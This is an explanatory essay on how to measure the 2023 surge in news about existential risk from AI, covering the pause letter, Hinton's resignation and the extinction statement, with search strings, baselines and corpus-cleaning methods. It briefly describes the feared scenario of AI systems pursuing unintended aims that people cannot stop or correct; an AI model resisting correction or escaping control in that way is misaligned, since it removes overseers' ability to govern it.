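# Measuring the 2023 surge in news about existential risk from AI

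## What happened between March and June 2023

In the spring of 2023, three events turned the possibility that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity from a subject mostly for specialists into a regular topic of mainstream news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems (the pause letter). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to talk about the dangers of AI. Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence warning about human extinction (the extinction statement). The dates of these events matter because most measures of the change in news compare coverage before and after a particular day.

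An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's ability to shape its own future. The usual worry about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and then be unable to stop or correct them. An existential-risk story is a news item that reports or discusses, sceptically or otherwise, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

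| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | – |
| 29 March | First press reports of the pause letter; Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time | 15 |
| 1 May | The New York Times reports Hinton's departure from Google | 33 |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies in the US Senate | 15 |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement | 14 |
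| 5 June | Press reports of a warning by Rishi Sunak's AI adviser | 6 |

### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its language model GPT-4 on 14 March. The company said the model was less capable than people in many real situations but showed "human-level performance" on various professional and academic tests (quoted in Willison, 2023).

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, according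 to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The New York Times reporter Kevin Roose (2023) later pointed out in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few came from the leading AI companies. However, the institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

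The letter is dated 22 March, which is too early to start counting news stories. Fortune (2023) published a report online at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time on 29 March, when the letter had just over 1,100 signatories. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) has the same date, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. An embargo probably explains the gap. The Future of Life Institute had meant to hold the letter back, but somebody shared it early on social media, and some people maliciously added false names before the institute was ready to publish. A seven-day count that began on 22 March would end on 28 March and miss all of these reports.

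The letter's central passage consists of four questions: Should people let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth"? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The first two concern propaganda and employment. The third, about human obsolescence, can be read as being about permanent loss of control or about a more ordinary fear of being outdone. Only the fourth is plainly about permanent loss of control, and the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

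The pause letter's first footnote is just as mixed. It lists twelve works to support the claim of profound risks to society and humanity, including a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the harms of large language models, a study of GPT's effects on the labour market, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The letter's proposed remedies included a new regulator, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. So a journalist could write a full and fair story about the letter, quoting Musk on the need for rules or an economist on jobs, without mentioning the end of humanity. Anyone who counts every story about the letter as an existential-risk story will overcount, and would have to read the stories to know by how much.

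Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, left no such ambiguity in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time (Yudkowsky, 2023). He had not signed the letter because he thought it was "understating the seriousness of the situation". He expected everyone on Earth to die if development went on, and he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by an airstrike on a rogue data centre. A story about this article is almost necessarily about existential risk. Because the article appeared on the day the press took up the letter, dates alone cannot separate their effects.

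### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. He had worked at Google since 2013. The New York Times published an interview with him on Monday 1 May. Hinton confirmed the same day that he had resigned the week before, in late April, according to Pakistan's Daily Times. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and he denied wanting to criticise Google. His age was also a reason, according to Brown, who covered a conference where Hinton spoke two days after the interview.

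The first reports said less about extinction than people later remembered. Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, a story for Fortune on the day of the interview, led with Hinton's regret that "bad actors" could misuse the technology. The story then turned to fake images and text, which might leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, and to job losses. Prakash noted that Hinton had not signed the pause letter but thought companies should not scale AI up further until they knew "whether they can control it". That remark is the closest the story comes to existential risk, and careful readers could disagree about whether it counts as a mention.

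Three days later, on 4 May, Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton from another interview, in which he expected machines to become much more intelligent than people and asked, "How do we survive that?" Both Fortune stories cover Hinton's resignation, but only the second is clearly about existential risk.

By June some journalists were combining Hinton's resignation and his warning about humanity into a single event. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* describes him, in its background paragraph, as resigning with a warning that AI in the wrong hands "could spell the end of humanity". This compresses what he told reporters over several days and makes his resignation seem more focused on that threat than it was on 1 May.

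### Altman in the Senate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

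Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in that reply. A reporter covering the exchange could therefore have written about human survival, unemployment or neither. Much of the rest of the session dealt with elections, privacy and who should regulate AI.

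### The extinction statement

On Tuesday 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the AI safety movement's second document of the spring, which left much less room for interpretation than the first. In a single sentence of 22 words, the center said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or any other measure. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short because people who agreed on the danger disagreed about its exact nature and about what to do, and a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message".

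The signatories also differed from the letter's. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Barto signed both the statement and the letter. Roose put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Meta's leaders did not sign, including LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The statement made a better story for the press than the letter had, because people racing to build the technology were now warning that it might kill everyone.

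The choice of words carried over into the coverage. Reuters had used "risks to society" in its March headline, but the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien opened his account of the statement with the perils that AI "poses to humankind". Critics also had to address extinction, if only to dismiss it. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted Emily Bender, a linguist whose work the pause letter had cited, as saying that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. That article counts as an existential-risk story even though Goudarzi was clearly unconvinced.

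Roose called the extinction statement an "open letter", and The Independent called it a letter, so a database search of June stories for "open letter" and "AI" will return stories about the statement, the March pause letter, or both.

### A warning from Downing Street's adviser

In early June, TalkTV interviewed Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister Rishi Sunak on a government taskforce for AI models. The Irish Times published *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) on 5 June, and other papers ran similar headlines about AI that could "kill many humans" within two years. Clifford had spoken more narrowly of biological weapons and cyberattacks that could kill "many humans – not all humans", as The Independent quoted him. Asked separately for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero". Clifford later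 said that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET, Britain's professional body for engineers.

The reports still qualify as existential-risk stories if they include the second answer or his remark about systems that humans could struggle to control. The headline alone does not show whether a report qualifies, so a count based on headlines would classify some of these stories correctly only by luck.

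### How to compare coverage before and after an event

Four ideas recur in any attempt to put numbers on such a sequence, and an invented example is enough to explain them. Suppose a group of newspapers published 56 existential-risk stories in the 28 days before some event, and 50 in the seven days that began with it. The event window is the stretch of days before and after an event over which one compares coverage, in this case 35 days. The baseline is the level of coverage one would expect had the event not happened. If the earlier four weeks are a fair guide, it is two stories a day, or 14 for the week. Excess coverage is the number of stories above the baseline:

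50 − 14 = 36 stories.

Suppose the same newspapers ran 560 stories about AI in the first 28 days, before the event, and 250 in the week after it. The existential-risk share of AI coverage is the number of existential-risk stories divided by the number of all AI stories in the same outlets and period. It would rise from 10 per cent (56/560) to 20 per cent (50/250). Existential-risk stories would run at about 3.6 times their baseline rate, but their share would only double because the papers were also publishing more about AI in general. Reports on the same week could therefore correctly say that coverage more than tripled or that it doubled, depending on which measure they used.

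The baseline is the hardest of these to get right because the events of 2023 came so close together. The 28 days before the extinction statement, 2 to 29 May, begin the day after the Hinton interview and include the Senate hearing, so they don't show what coverage would have been without a surge. If those events had raised ordinary coverage in the example from two stories a day to four, the expected number for the week would be 28 and the excess only 22, even though the week's actual coverage was the same. A February baseline avoids this problem, but the excess after 30 May then includes any coverage left over from the earlier events, so it can't all be credited to the statement. I would use the February baseline to measure the whole surge, but neither baseline cleanly isolates the effect of a single event.

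A seven-day window starting on 30 May ends on 5 June, so it can include the Clifford stories, which appeared that day. GPT-4 was released in the middle of the four-week baseline before the pause letter. If most stories about its release dealt with the product, they lowered the share of existential-risk stories in the baseline and made the later rise look steeper.

Observers at the time noticed a change in the coverage. Two days after their letter reached the press, the staff of the Future of Life Institute described the media attention as "intense". In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), published on 7 June, Jon Allsop and Mike Laws of the Columbia Journalism Review observed that dire warnings about AI had "become more common of late", though these included warnings about jobs and misinformation. Neither remark came with a count. A measurement still has to establish how large the surge was, in number of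 stories and as a share of AI coverage; when it peaked, and after which event; whom journalists quoted; and how long it lasted before coverage fell back towards its earlier level.

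## Deciding what counts as an existential-risk story

Anyone who counts existential-risk stories has to choose which words to search for, what unit to count, which archive to search, how to treat copies of the same story and how to check the results by hand. Each choice can change the apparent size of the surge, and the choice of search words can also change the date of its peak.

### Nerlich's search of 8 June 2023

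Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham ran one of the early counts while the surge was still going on. On 8 June she searched Nexis, a commercial archive of newspapers and other news sources. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, printed her query like this:

```
'existential risk' AND AI OR 'artificial intelligence'
```

She found over 2,000 articles since 2005 in the archive's English-language news. When she narrowed the search to UK newspapers, she got about 200, the earliest from 2007.

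A database can read this query in two ways. If it handles OR before AND, it looks for articles that contain "existential risk" and also one of the two names for the technology:

```
"existential risk" AND (AI OR "artificial intelligence")
```

If it handles AND before OR, it returns every article that contains the words "artificial intelligence", whether or not the article has anything to do with risk:

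```
("existential risk" AND AI) OR "artificial intelligence"
```

Nexis processes OR first, according to *Connector Order and Priority* (2020), LexisNexis' help for the university edition. But Web of Science, a database of academic papers, processes AND before OR, according to its help page, *Search Operators*. The same query there would therefore return many irrelevant papers.

The size of Nerlich's result also suggests the narrower search. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from only 18 news sites in a single year. A search for every article on artificial intelligence in all English-language news since 2005 would have returned far more than 2,000. Parentheses in the query make this kind of inference unnecessary, because Nexis processes the terms inside them first, as LexisNexis' *Parentheses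 to group terms in searches* explains.

The narrower search has a different weakness because it depends on one exact phrase. The most recent UK headline in Nerlich's results, from The Times, was "US will join Sunak summit to rein in 'existential' AI risk". The headline would not match, because "AI" separates "existential" from "risk". The search presumably found the article because the phrase appeared in its text, and would have missed similar articles that didn't use it.

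Nerlich mentions that her corpus did not include BBC News's summary of the extinction statement. The search phrase may not be the reason, since she had limited the search to UK newspapers and the BBC is a broadcaster.

Her total also covers about 18 years, and she gives no separate figure for the spring of 2023. The total shows that the press covered the subject long before the surge, but not how big the surge was.

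### "Extinction" or "existential risk"

A search for "existential risk" systematically misses some stories because the Center for AI Safety deliberately avoided the phrase. Hendrycks told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that "existential risk" "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people" (*How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, 2023). The center wrote "risk of extinction" to make clear that it did not mean a ruined economy.

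Reporters followed the center's wording. Roose's New York Times report on the statement used "extinction" and "existential threat" but never "existential risk", so Nerlich's query would miss one of the most prominent stories of the period. The New York Times also writes "A.I." with full stops, even when it quotes the statement, and the only plain "AI" in the text of Roose's report is in the center's name. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* contains only the plural "existential risks", in a quotation from Sunak.

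Both terms can miss coverage of the pause letter. Its main text contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", and reporters who paraphrased it had to find their own words. WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, mentioned the distant prospect of AI systems that could "replace humans and remake civilization".

So a count of "extinction" would probably jump on 30 May however much the press had written about the same danger in April, while a count of "existential risk" could miss much of that jump. Two researchers using the same newspapers and dates could disagree about which event produced the peak. Even a search for both terms would miss some stories. A Columbia Journalism Review article on ChatGPT coverage quotes a headline in which the "Godfather of AI" warns that AI "could kill humans and there might be no way to stop it". The story is plainly about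 existential risk, but its headline contains neither term.

Widening the search brings in stories that don't belong, many of them about the survival of a business. One sentence in Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus describes Google's "code red" over ChatGPT's threat to its search business. If the reporter had written "existential threat", as business reporters often do, the sentence would have matched a search for that phrase. A hypothetical headline such as "AI is an existential threat to illustrators" would match too. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Columbia Journalism Review that coverage of a new technology often predicts an "apocalypse for industry XYZ", so such language is to be expected.

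Affiliations can also produce false hits. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes several people from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. An article that quotes one of them on unemployment and gives the affiliation will match "existential risk" without discussing it. The Independent's Andy Martin, whom Nerlich quotes, joked in 2022 that the word "existential" had gone "from nervous breakdown to social collapse". But it still has its older sense of personal angst, so searching for that word alone can return unrelated articles too.

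Some researchers search more broadly and sort the results afterwards. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) kept every Wall Street Journal article that had at least one term from a list of AI words and one from a list of risk words. That left 7,787 of 387,051 articles, or about 2 per cent. These articles cover AI risk of any kind, so they would need sorting before they could be used to measure coverage of existential risk.

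*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts its articles into categories of risk instead of matching a phrase. The figure for existential risks is 6.7 per cent in North American coverage and 9.0 per cent in European coverage. The North American percentages add up to more than 100, so an article can evidently fall into more than one category. Changes in vocabulary affect sorting by meaning much less than phrase matching, but the result depends on how well the person or program interprets the category.

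The list of AI words also matters, because it sets the denominator for the existential-risk share of AI coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists "A.I." separately, which captures the New York Times's spelling. It also includes "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "facial recognition". Searching for the full list would find more AI stories, and so give a lower existential-risk share, than searching only for "AI" and "artificial intelligence".

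### Articles, headlines, sentences or airtime

Most researchers count articles. An article counts once whether the danger fills the front page or takes up one sentence near the end, so the total measures how widely the idea spread but is a poor measure of its prominence. The "atleast" command in Nexis partly fixes this by finding only articles that use a word at least a given number of times. For example, atleast3(extinction) would remove most passing mentions.

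A stricter method is to classify stories by their headlines alone. Roe and Perkins, whose work Ryazanov and colleagues discuss, did this for 671 UK news items from January to May 2023. Researchers who use this method can identify the stories that editors chose to promote with a particular theme. But they miss every report that discusses extinction only in the body text, and they take headlines like those about Clifford at face value.

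Ryazanov and colleagues instead used 49,120 sentences that mention AI, about eight per article, so a long feature counts for more than a short news report. They left out sentences that refer to AI only by a pronoun. If a reporter wrote "Hinton fears what AI will become. It could wipe us out", they would leave out the second sentence, which contains the warning.

Airtime is the natural unit for television. The Internet Archive's TV News Archive records news broadcasts, and the GDELT Project runs a tool that searches their closed captions. The tool divides each broadcast into 15-second clips, and by default all the search terms must fall within a single clip. If a presenter introduces an item on artificial intelligence and a guest first says "extinction" 20 seconds later, the search misses it. A "context" option, worth using for this subject, extends the search to 15 seconds before and after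 the clip.

A 50 per cent rise in articles doesn't necessarily mean the same rise in headlines or airtime. Researchers can cautiously compare growth rates across these units, but they can't add the counts together.

### What the archives can show

Nexis, Media Cloud and the TV News Archive all cover the spring of 2023, but they hold different material. Media Cloud is a free, nonprofit archive of online news, and *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form. The table draws on that paper, LexisNexis's help pages and the GDELT Project's documentation.

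| Archive | What a search can show for March to June 2023 | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Nexis | The full text of matching articles, including many from subscription newspapers | Articles from publishers without a current contract |
| Media Cloud | The number of matching web pages per day, and their percentage of all stories from the chosen outlets | The text of the articles, and many pages behind paywalls |
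| TV News Archive | The percentage of each station's airtime that matches, by day or hour | Anything missing from the captions, and stations or hours that the archive didn't record |

Nexis is the best of the three for reading what journalists wrote, but the same search can return different totals at different times. Karstens, Soules and Dietrich (2023), in *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases*, found this by repeating identical searches in Nexis Uni and a rival archive, Factiva, between February and October 2019. Most weekly changes were below 1 per cent, but the number of Associated Press stories Factiva returned once nearly doubled. Publishers also drop out of the databases without notice when their contracts end. Running Nerlich's exact query today for spring 2023 may therefore not reproduce her figures.

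Karstens and colleagues also found that Factiva could leave out the final day of a date range. For a seven-day window starting on 30 May, that would exclude the first stories about Clifford, which appeared on 5 June. Searching one day beyond the window and discarding any results from the extra day avoids the problem.

Media Cloud is better suited to a daily curve because it reports both the number of matching stories and their percentage of everything the chosen outlets published. The percentage is safer than the count. Bermejo and colleagues report that the total volume of stories in the archive has fallen since 2022, but they don't know why. They suspect tighter restrictions on automated collection or the decline of RSS feeds, which sites use to announce new articles. If the archive was missing more stories by June than in February, a raw count would understate the surge. The percentage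 corrects for this only if the missing stories resemble the rest.

Media Cloud's team also replaced its old system in December 2023 and finished reprocessing the older material in September 2025. Anyone who now repeats a search from the summer of 2023 is using the rebuilt archive, so the numbers may not match.

The GDELT Project recommends percentages for television too, since stations devote different amounts of time to news. Its tool can display the total airtime recorded each day, which a researcher should check before concluding that a day had little coverage, because the recording may have stopped for a few hours. The tool uses Coordinated Universal Time by default, so a programme broadcast in New York at 9 p.m. on 30 May appears under 31 May. It can also smooth the curve with a moving average, which shifts peaks later. Some of the events in this surge came only 6 to 15 days apart, so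 it is better to turn smoothing off and set the time zone to New York.

By the middle of 2023, the Columbia Journalism Review had used both Media Cloud and the television data to count mentions of ChatGPT. Its reporters could have used the same tools to count existential-risk stories, but they did not.

### Copies and stray pages

On 30 May many outlets published the same few reports. WHYY and MPR News, both member stations of the American public radio network NPR, posted its report *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) on their websites. Media Cloud would count this as two stories because it defines a story as a unique web address. Comparing headlines would catch this pair but not every copy. For example, the Bangladesh Post reprinted a BBC report under a new headline, *AI could lead to extinction of humanity* (2023).

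Counting the NPR report once measures how much journalists wrote, while counting it on every site measures how often readers could come across the warning. The two totals will differ most on days when many sites republish a single agency report. Those are also the most likely days for a peak, so it makes sense to publish both totals.

The corpus built by Ryazanov and colleagues shows how much of a raw search cleaning can remove. They ran 54 Google searches, pairing each of three keywords ("AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning") with each of 18 popular news sites, and kept results published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023.

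| Step | Articles removed | Articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved by the searches | – | 15,539 |
| Not in English | 132 | 15,407 |
| Complete or near-complete duplicates | 4,827 | 10,580 |
| No mention of AI in the body of the article | 4,525 | 6,055 |

Cleaning removed 61 per cent of what the searches retrieved. Some duplicates arose from the search method, because an article about both ChatGPT and AI could turn up in two searches, so the duplicates don't measure how often newspapers copied one another. The pages in the last row matched because the term appeared elsewhere on the page, such as in its code. Of the 6,055 articles left, 209 mentioned ChatGPT but never AI, which is a good reason to include "ChatGPT" among the search words.

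This corpus is an incomplete record of the surge. Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription, including the New York Times, which had published the Hinton interview. The period they covered also ends the day after the extinction statement.

Using Google as the archive could also exaggerate the rise in coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues note signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages, and they were collecting their data in about June 2023. Suppose the 18 sites published 1,000 articles about AI in March and another 1,000 in May. If Google returned 40 per cent of the March articles and 60 per cent of the May ones, the researchers would find 400 and 600, a false rise of 50 per cent.

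They concluded that such biases did not seriously compromise their data. That is reasonable for comparing the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, as they did, because the difference was very large. But in a comparison of the pause letter with the extinction statement, a moderate preference for recent pages could determine which appears to have received more coverage. A useful test would be to count stories from the same sites in Media Cloud, which doesn't rank pages by date before counting them.

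### A search string and a way to check it

The following string for Nexis covers both of the main terms and several common paraphrases:

```
(ai or a.i. or "artificial intelligence" or chatgpt) and
(extinction or existential or
((kill! or wip! or destr! or end) w/5 (humans or humanity or "human race")) or
((lose or losing or loss) w/3 control))
```

The exclamation mark stands for any ending, so "wip!" finds both "wipe" and "wiping", and "w/5" means within five words. The inner parentheses are essential because without them Nexis would group all the words linked by "or" before measuring any distances. The search uses "existential" on its own to find "existential threat" and the "'existential' AI risk" of The Times as well as the usual phrase, but this also produces more false hits. Replacing "and" with "w/75", roughly the length of a paragraph, would remove many of them, along with some genuine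 stories.

Media Cloud needs a different form, because Media Cloud's *Advanced Search Query Guide* requires capital letters for AND and OR and writes distances after a phrase:

```
(AI OR "A.I." OR "artificial intelligence" OR ChatGPT) AND
(extinction OR existential OR "kill humans"~5 OR "wipe humanity"~5 OR
"destroy humanity"~5 OR "end humanity"~5 OR "lose control"~3 OR "loss control"~3)
```

Lower-case connectors are safer in Nexis, because LexisNexis warns users of a related service that capitals may produce unexpected results.

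Neither string has a track record, and both will miss some stories. Hinton's "How do we survive that?", for example, contains none of the terms. The vocabulary also changes over time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a wave of attention to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Anyone comparing 2023 with 2026 should add that term and run the longer string on both years.

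The following check takes two people a few days:

1. Choose the outlets and dates, then run the full string and its first line alone on the same day. The first line gives the number of AI stories. Save the query, the date of the search and the list of sources.
2. Group copies by comparing their text, and record the totals with and without them.
3. Draw 200 matching stories at random from the baseline and 200 from the surge. Both people read all of them separately and mark which ones report or discuss extinction or permanent loss of control.
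4. Draw 400 AI stories that the full string did not match, again from each period, and mark them in the same way.
5. Correct the count for each period separately.

Some disagreement between readers is normal. When two annotators sorted 400 sentences for Ryazanov and colleagues by whether AI appeared as a danger, they agreed in more than three-quarters of cases. Karstens and colleagues report that Nexis Uni's terms in 2020 let users keep downloaded articles for only 90 days, so the readers should save their decisions with each article's headline, outlet and date.

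Suppose the search string matches 1,000 of the 10,000 AI stories in the surge, and 150 of 200 sampled matches are genuine existential-risk stories. That suggests about 750 of the 1,000 matches are genuine. If 4 of 400 sampled non-matches also qualify, then about 1 per cent of the other 9,000 stories, or 90, do too, which brings the estimated total to 840. The estimate of missed stories is rough because it rests on only four cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 230.

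The baseline needs its own correction because the proportion of false matches may change over time. In February, "existential" might often have described a threat to Google's business, and by June mostly a threat to humanity. If half of 40 weekly matches were genuine in February and 90 per cent of 100 were genuine in June, the raw count would rise 2.5-fold, but the number of genuine stories would rise 4.5-fold, from 20 to 90.

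## How large the surge was

Nobody appears to have published a daily count of existential-risk stories for March to June 2023. Readers have to infer the size of the surge from studies of AI news in general, and these measure danger, anxiety or long-term risk instead of extinction.

A claim that the news became preoccupied with the end of humanity can mean two different things. Newspapers may have run more existential-risk stories, or such stories may have made up more of their AI coverage. A simple identity connects the two:

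growth in existential-risk stories = growth in AI stories × growth in their share of AI coverage

Growth here means the later figure divided by the earlier one. In the earlier invented example, AI stories appeared about 1.8 times as often as before and the share of them mentioning existential risk doubled, which multiplies to the 3.6-fold rise. If AI coverage grows sixfold and that share stays the same, readers will see six times as many warnings about extinction, even though journalists are no more inclined than before to see AI as a threat.

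### Danger in AI news before and after ChatGPT

The fullest data for this calculation come from Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after. They studied 18 news sites, of which eight were American, five British and five Indian. They also calculated the share of articles that used the language of danger in a sentence about AI.

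| Measure | Before launch | After launch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 times |
| Share with danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.19 times |
| Articles with danger language per month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 times |

The last row is the product of the first two. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, the sites would still have published about 317 such articles a month, so the change in share added only about 60. Logarithms divide the growth more fairly because they turn the multiplication into a sum. Volume contributes 1.85 and share 0.17 to a total of 2.03 (allowing for rounding), so volume accounts for about nine-tenths of the rise.

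The abstract of the same article puts the rise in media attention at "tenfold", but the body puts it at "more than 6 times". The version that Ryazanov and colleagues published in Minds and Machines in 2025 still has "tenfold" in its abstract. The closest match to "tenfold" in the body is the growth at the five Indian sites, which was about one order of magnitude. The monthly averages support "more than 6 times", so that is the better figure to quote.

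The figure of 6.4 is an average across outlets whose AI coverage grew by very different amounts. BuzzFeed published about three times as many AI articles after the launch as before. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before the launch, which implies growth of nearly a hundredfold. A researcher who sampled only a few of these sites could get almost any figure between those two, depending on which sites they chose.

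### What the researchers counted as danger

Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels words and phrases with the kind of situation they describe. The verb "warn", for example, gets the label Warning. They picked 19 labels for danger or related subjects such as deception, weapons and crime, and an article qualified if any of these labels appeared in a sentence about AI.

An article can count as dangerous very easily. One of the 19 labels covers undesirable situations of every kind, and the word "problem" triggered it in 82 per cent of cases. A positive article about a hospital using AI to solve a scheduling problem could therefore count. This helps explain why more than a third of AI articles already counted as dangerous in the summer of 2022.

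Articles also devoted more space to AI after the launch. The average number of mentions rose from 8.8 to 11.8 per article, and the longer an article discusses AI, the likelier it is to contain at least one danger label. A rough calculation suggests that this matters a good deal. The program attached about 62 labels of all kinds per article before the launch and about 73 after it. If every label had the same small, independent chance of being a danger label in both periods, the extra length alone would have raised the share of articles with at least one from 37.7 per cent to

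1 − (1 − 0.377)^(73.5/61.8) ≈ 43 per cent.

The actual figure was 44.8 per cent, so article length could explain most of the rise. The true effect of length is probably smaller, because danger words tend to cluster in the same articles. The share of all labels that are danger labels is a better guide to tone, since article length does not affect it in this way. That share rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, or by about a quarter.

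The individual labels changed by very different amounts. The last column of this table compares each label's share of all labels before and after the launch, calculated from the counts in the article's appendix.

| Label | Number before | Number after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 3.0 times |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 1.9 times |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 1.4 times |
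| Killing | 45 | 430 | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Destroying | 25 | 212 | 1.1 times (not significant) |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 0.9 times (not significant) |
| Predicament (mostly "problem") | 98 | 452 | 0.6 times |

The number of warnings rose 23-fold, and their share tripled. But a warning can be about anything, including exam cheating, and in 18 per cent of cases the mention of AI described whoever gave the warning, as in "AI experts warned". The labels whose names come closest to extinction are Killing, Destroying and Catastrophe. Each appeared at least six times as often after the launch, but none of their shares changed significantly.

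Two people hand-coded a random sample of 400 sentences with a danger label, 200 from each period. One coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other found 31 and 67.5 per cent. In the rest, AI was neutral or helped against the danger, for example by detecting a disease. This is stronger evidence than the article share that the tone became darker, because a person decided what each sentence meant.

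Much of the change came from specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. It rose from 13 to 28 per cent according to one coder and from 16 to 30.5 per cent according to the other. With samples of 200, chance alone means that the true share could have grown by a factor of anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.3. This group could include both a warning that AI might end civilisation and a minister's promise to manage "AI risks", so the doubling could reflect a large rise in existential-risk stories or hardly any rise.

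Mentions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a closer measure of the subject, since AGI figures in many arguments about loss of control. The term usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The number of articles that mentioned it rose from 15 to 100, but their share stayed at about 1.9 per cent. This would mean that practically all the growth came from the larger total number of articles, but only if AGI were a good stand-in for existential risk. It is a weak one because business stories also mention AGI, which OpenAI describes as its mission, while a report on Hinton's fears may never use the term. The earlier share is also uncertain, since with only 15 articles it could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent.

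### Why the spring may have been different

These comparisons are between the periods before and after the launch of ChatGPT, but the surge in existential-risk stories began four months after the launch. Of the 183 days in the later period, 119 came before the first press reports of the pause letter. The data include only the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement.

The average could therefore hide a sharp change in the spring. If the share of articles with danger language stayed at 37.7 per cent until the letter, and the sites published the same number of articles every day, the share after the letter must have been about 58 per cent for the six-month average to reach 44.8 per cent. The whole rise could equally have come in December, when teachers were worrying about essays written by ChatGPT, and the letter could have made no difference. Ryazanov and colleagues offer to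 share their data on request, and splitting the later period at 29 March would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) gives a better idea of how much AI news there was in the spring. It covers 1,682 newspaper headlines about AI published between 1 June 2022 and 31 May 2023 in one national and one regional paper from each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany. There were 273 headlines in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 in the six months after it, 5.16 times as many. That is reasonably close to the 6.4 of Ryazanov and colleagues, given that the two studies used different archives and had only The Guardian in common.

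The monthly count rose continuously from 44 in November to 446 in May. That is a tenfold rise, but comparing the two half-years gives a fivefold rise, so a growth figure means little without the dates it compares.

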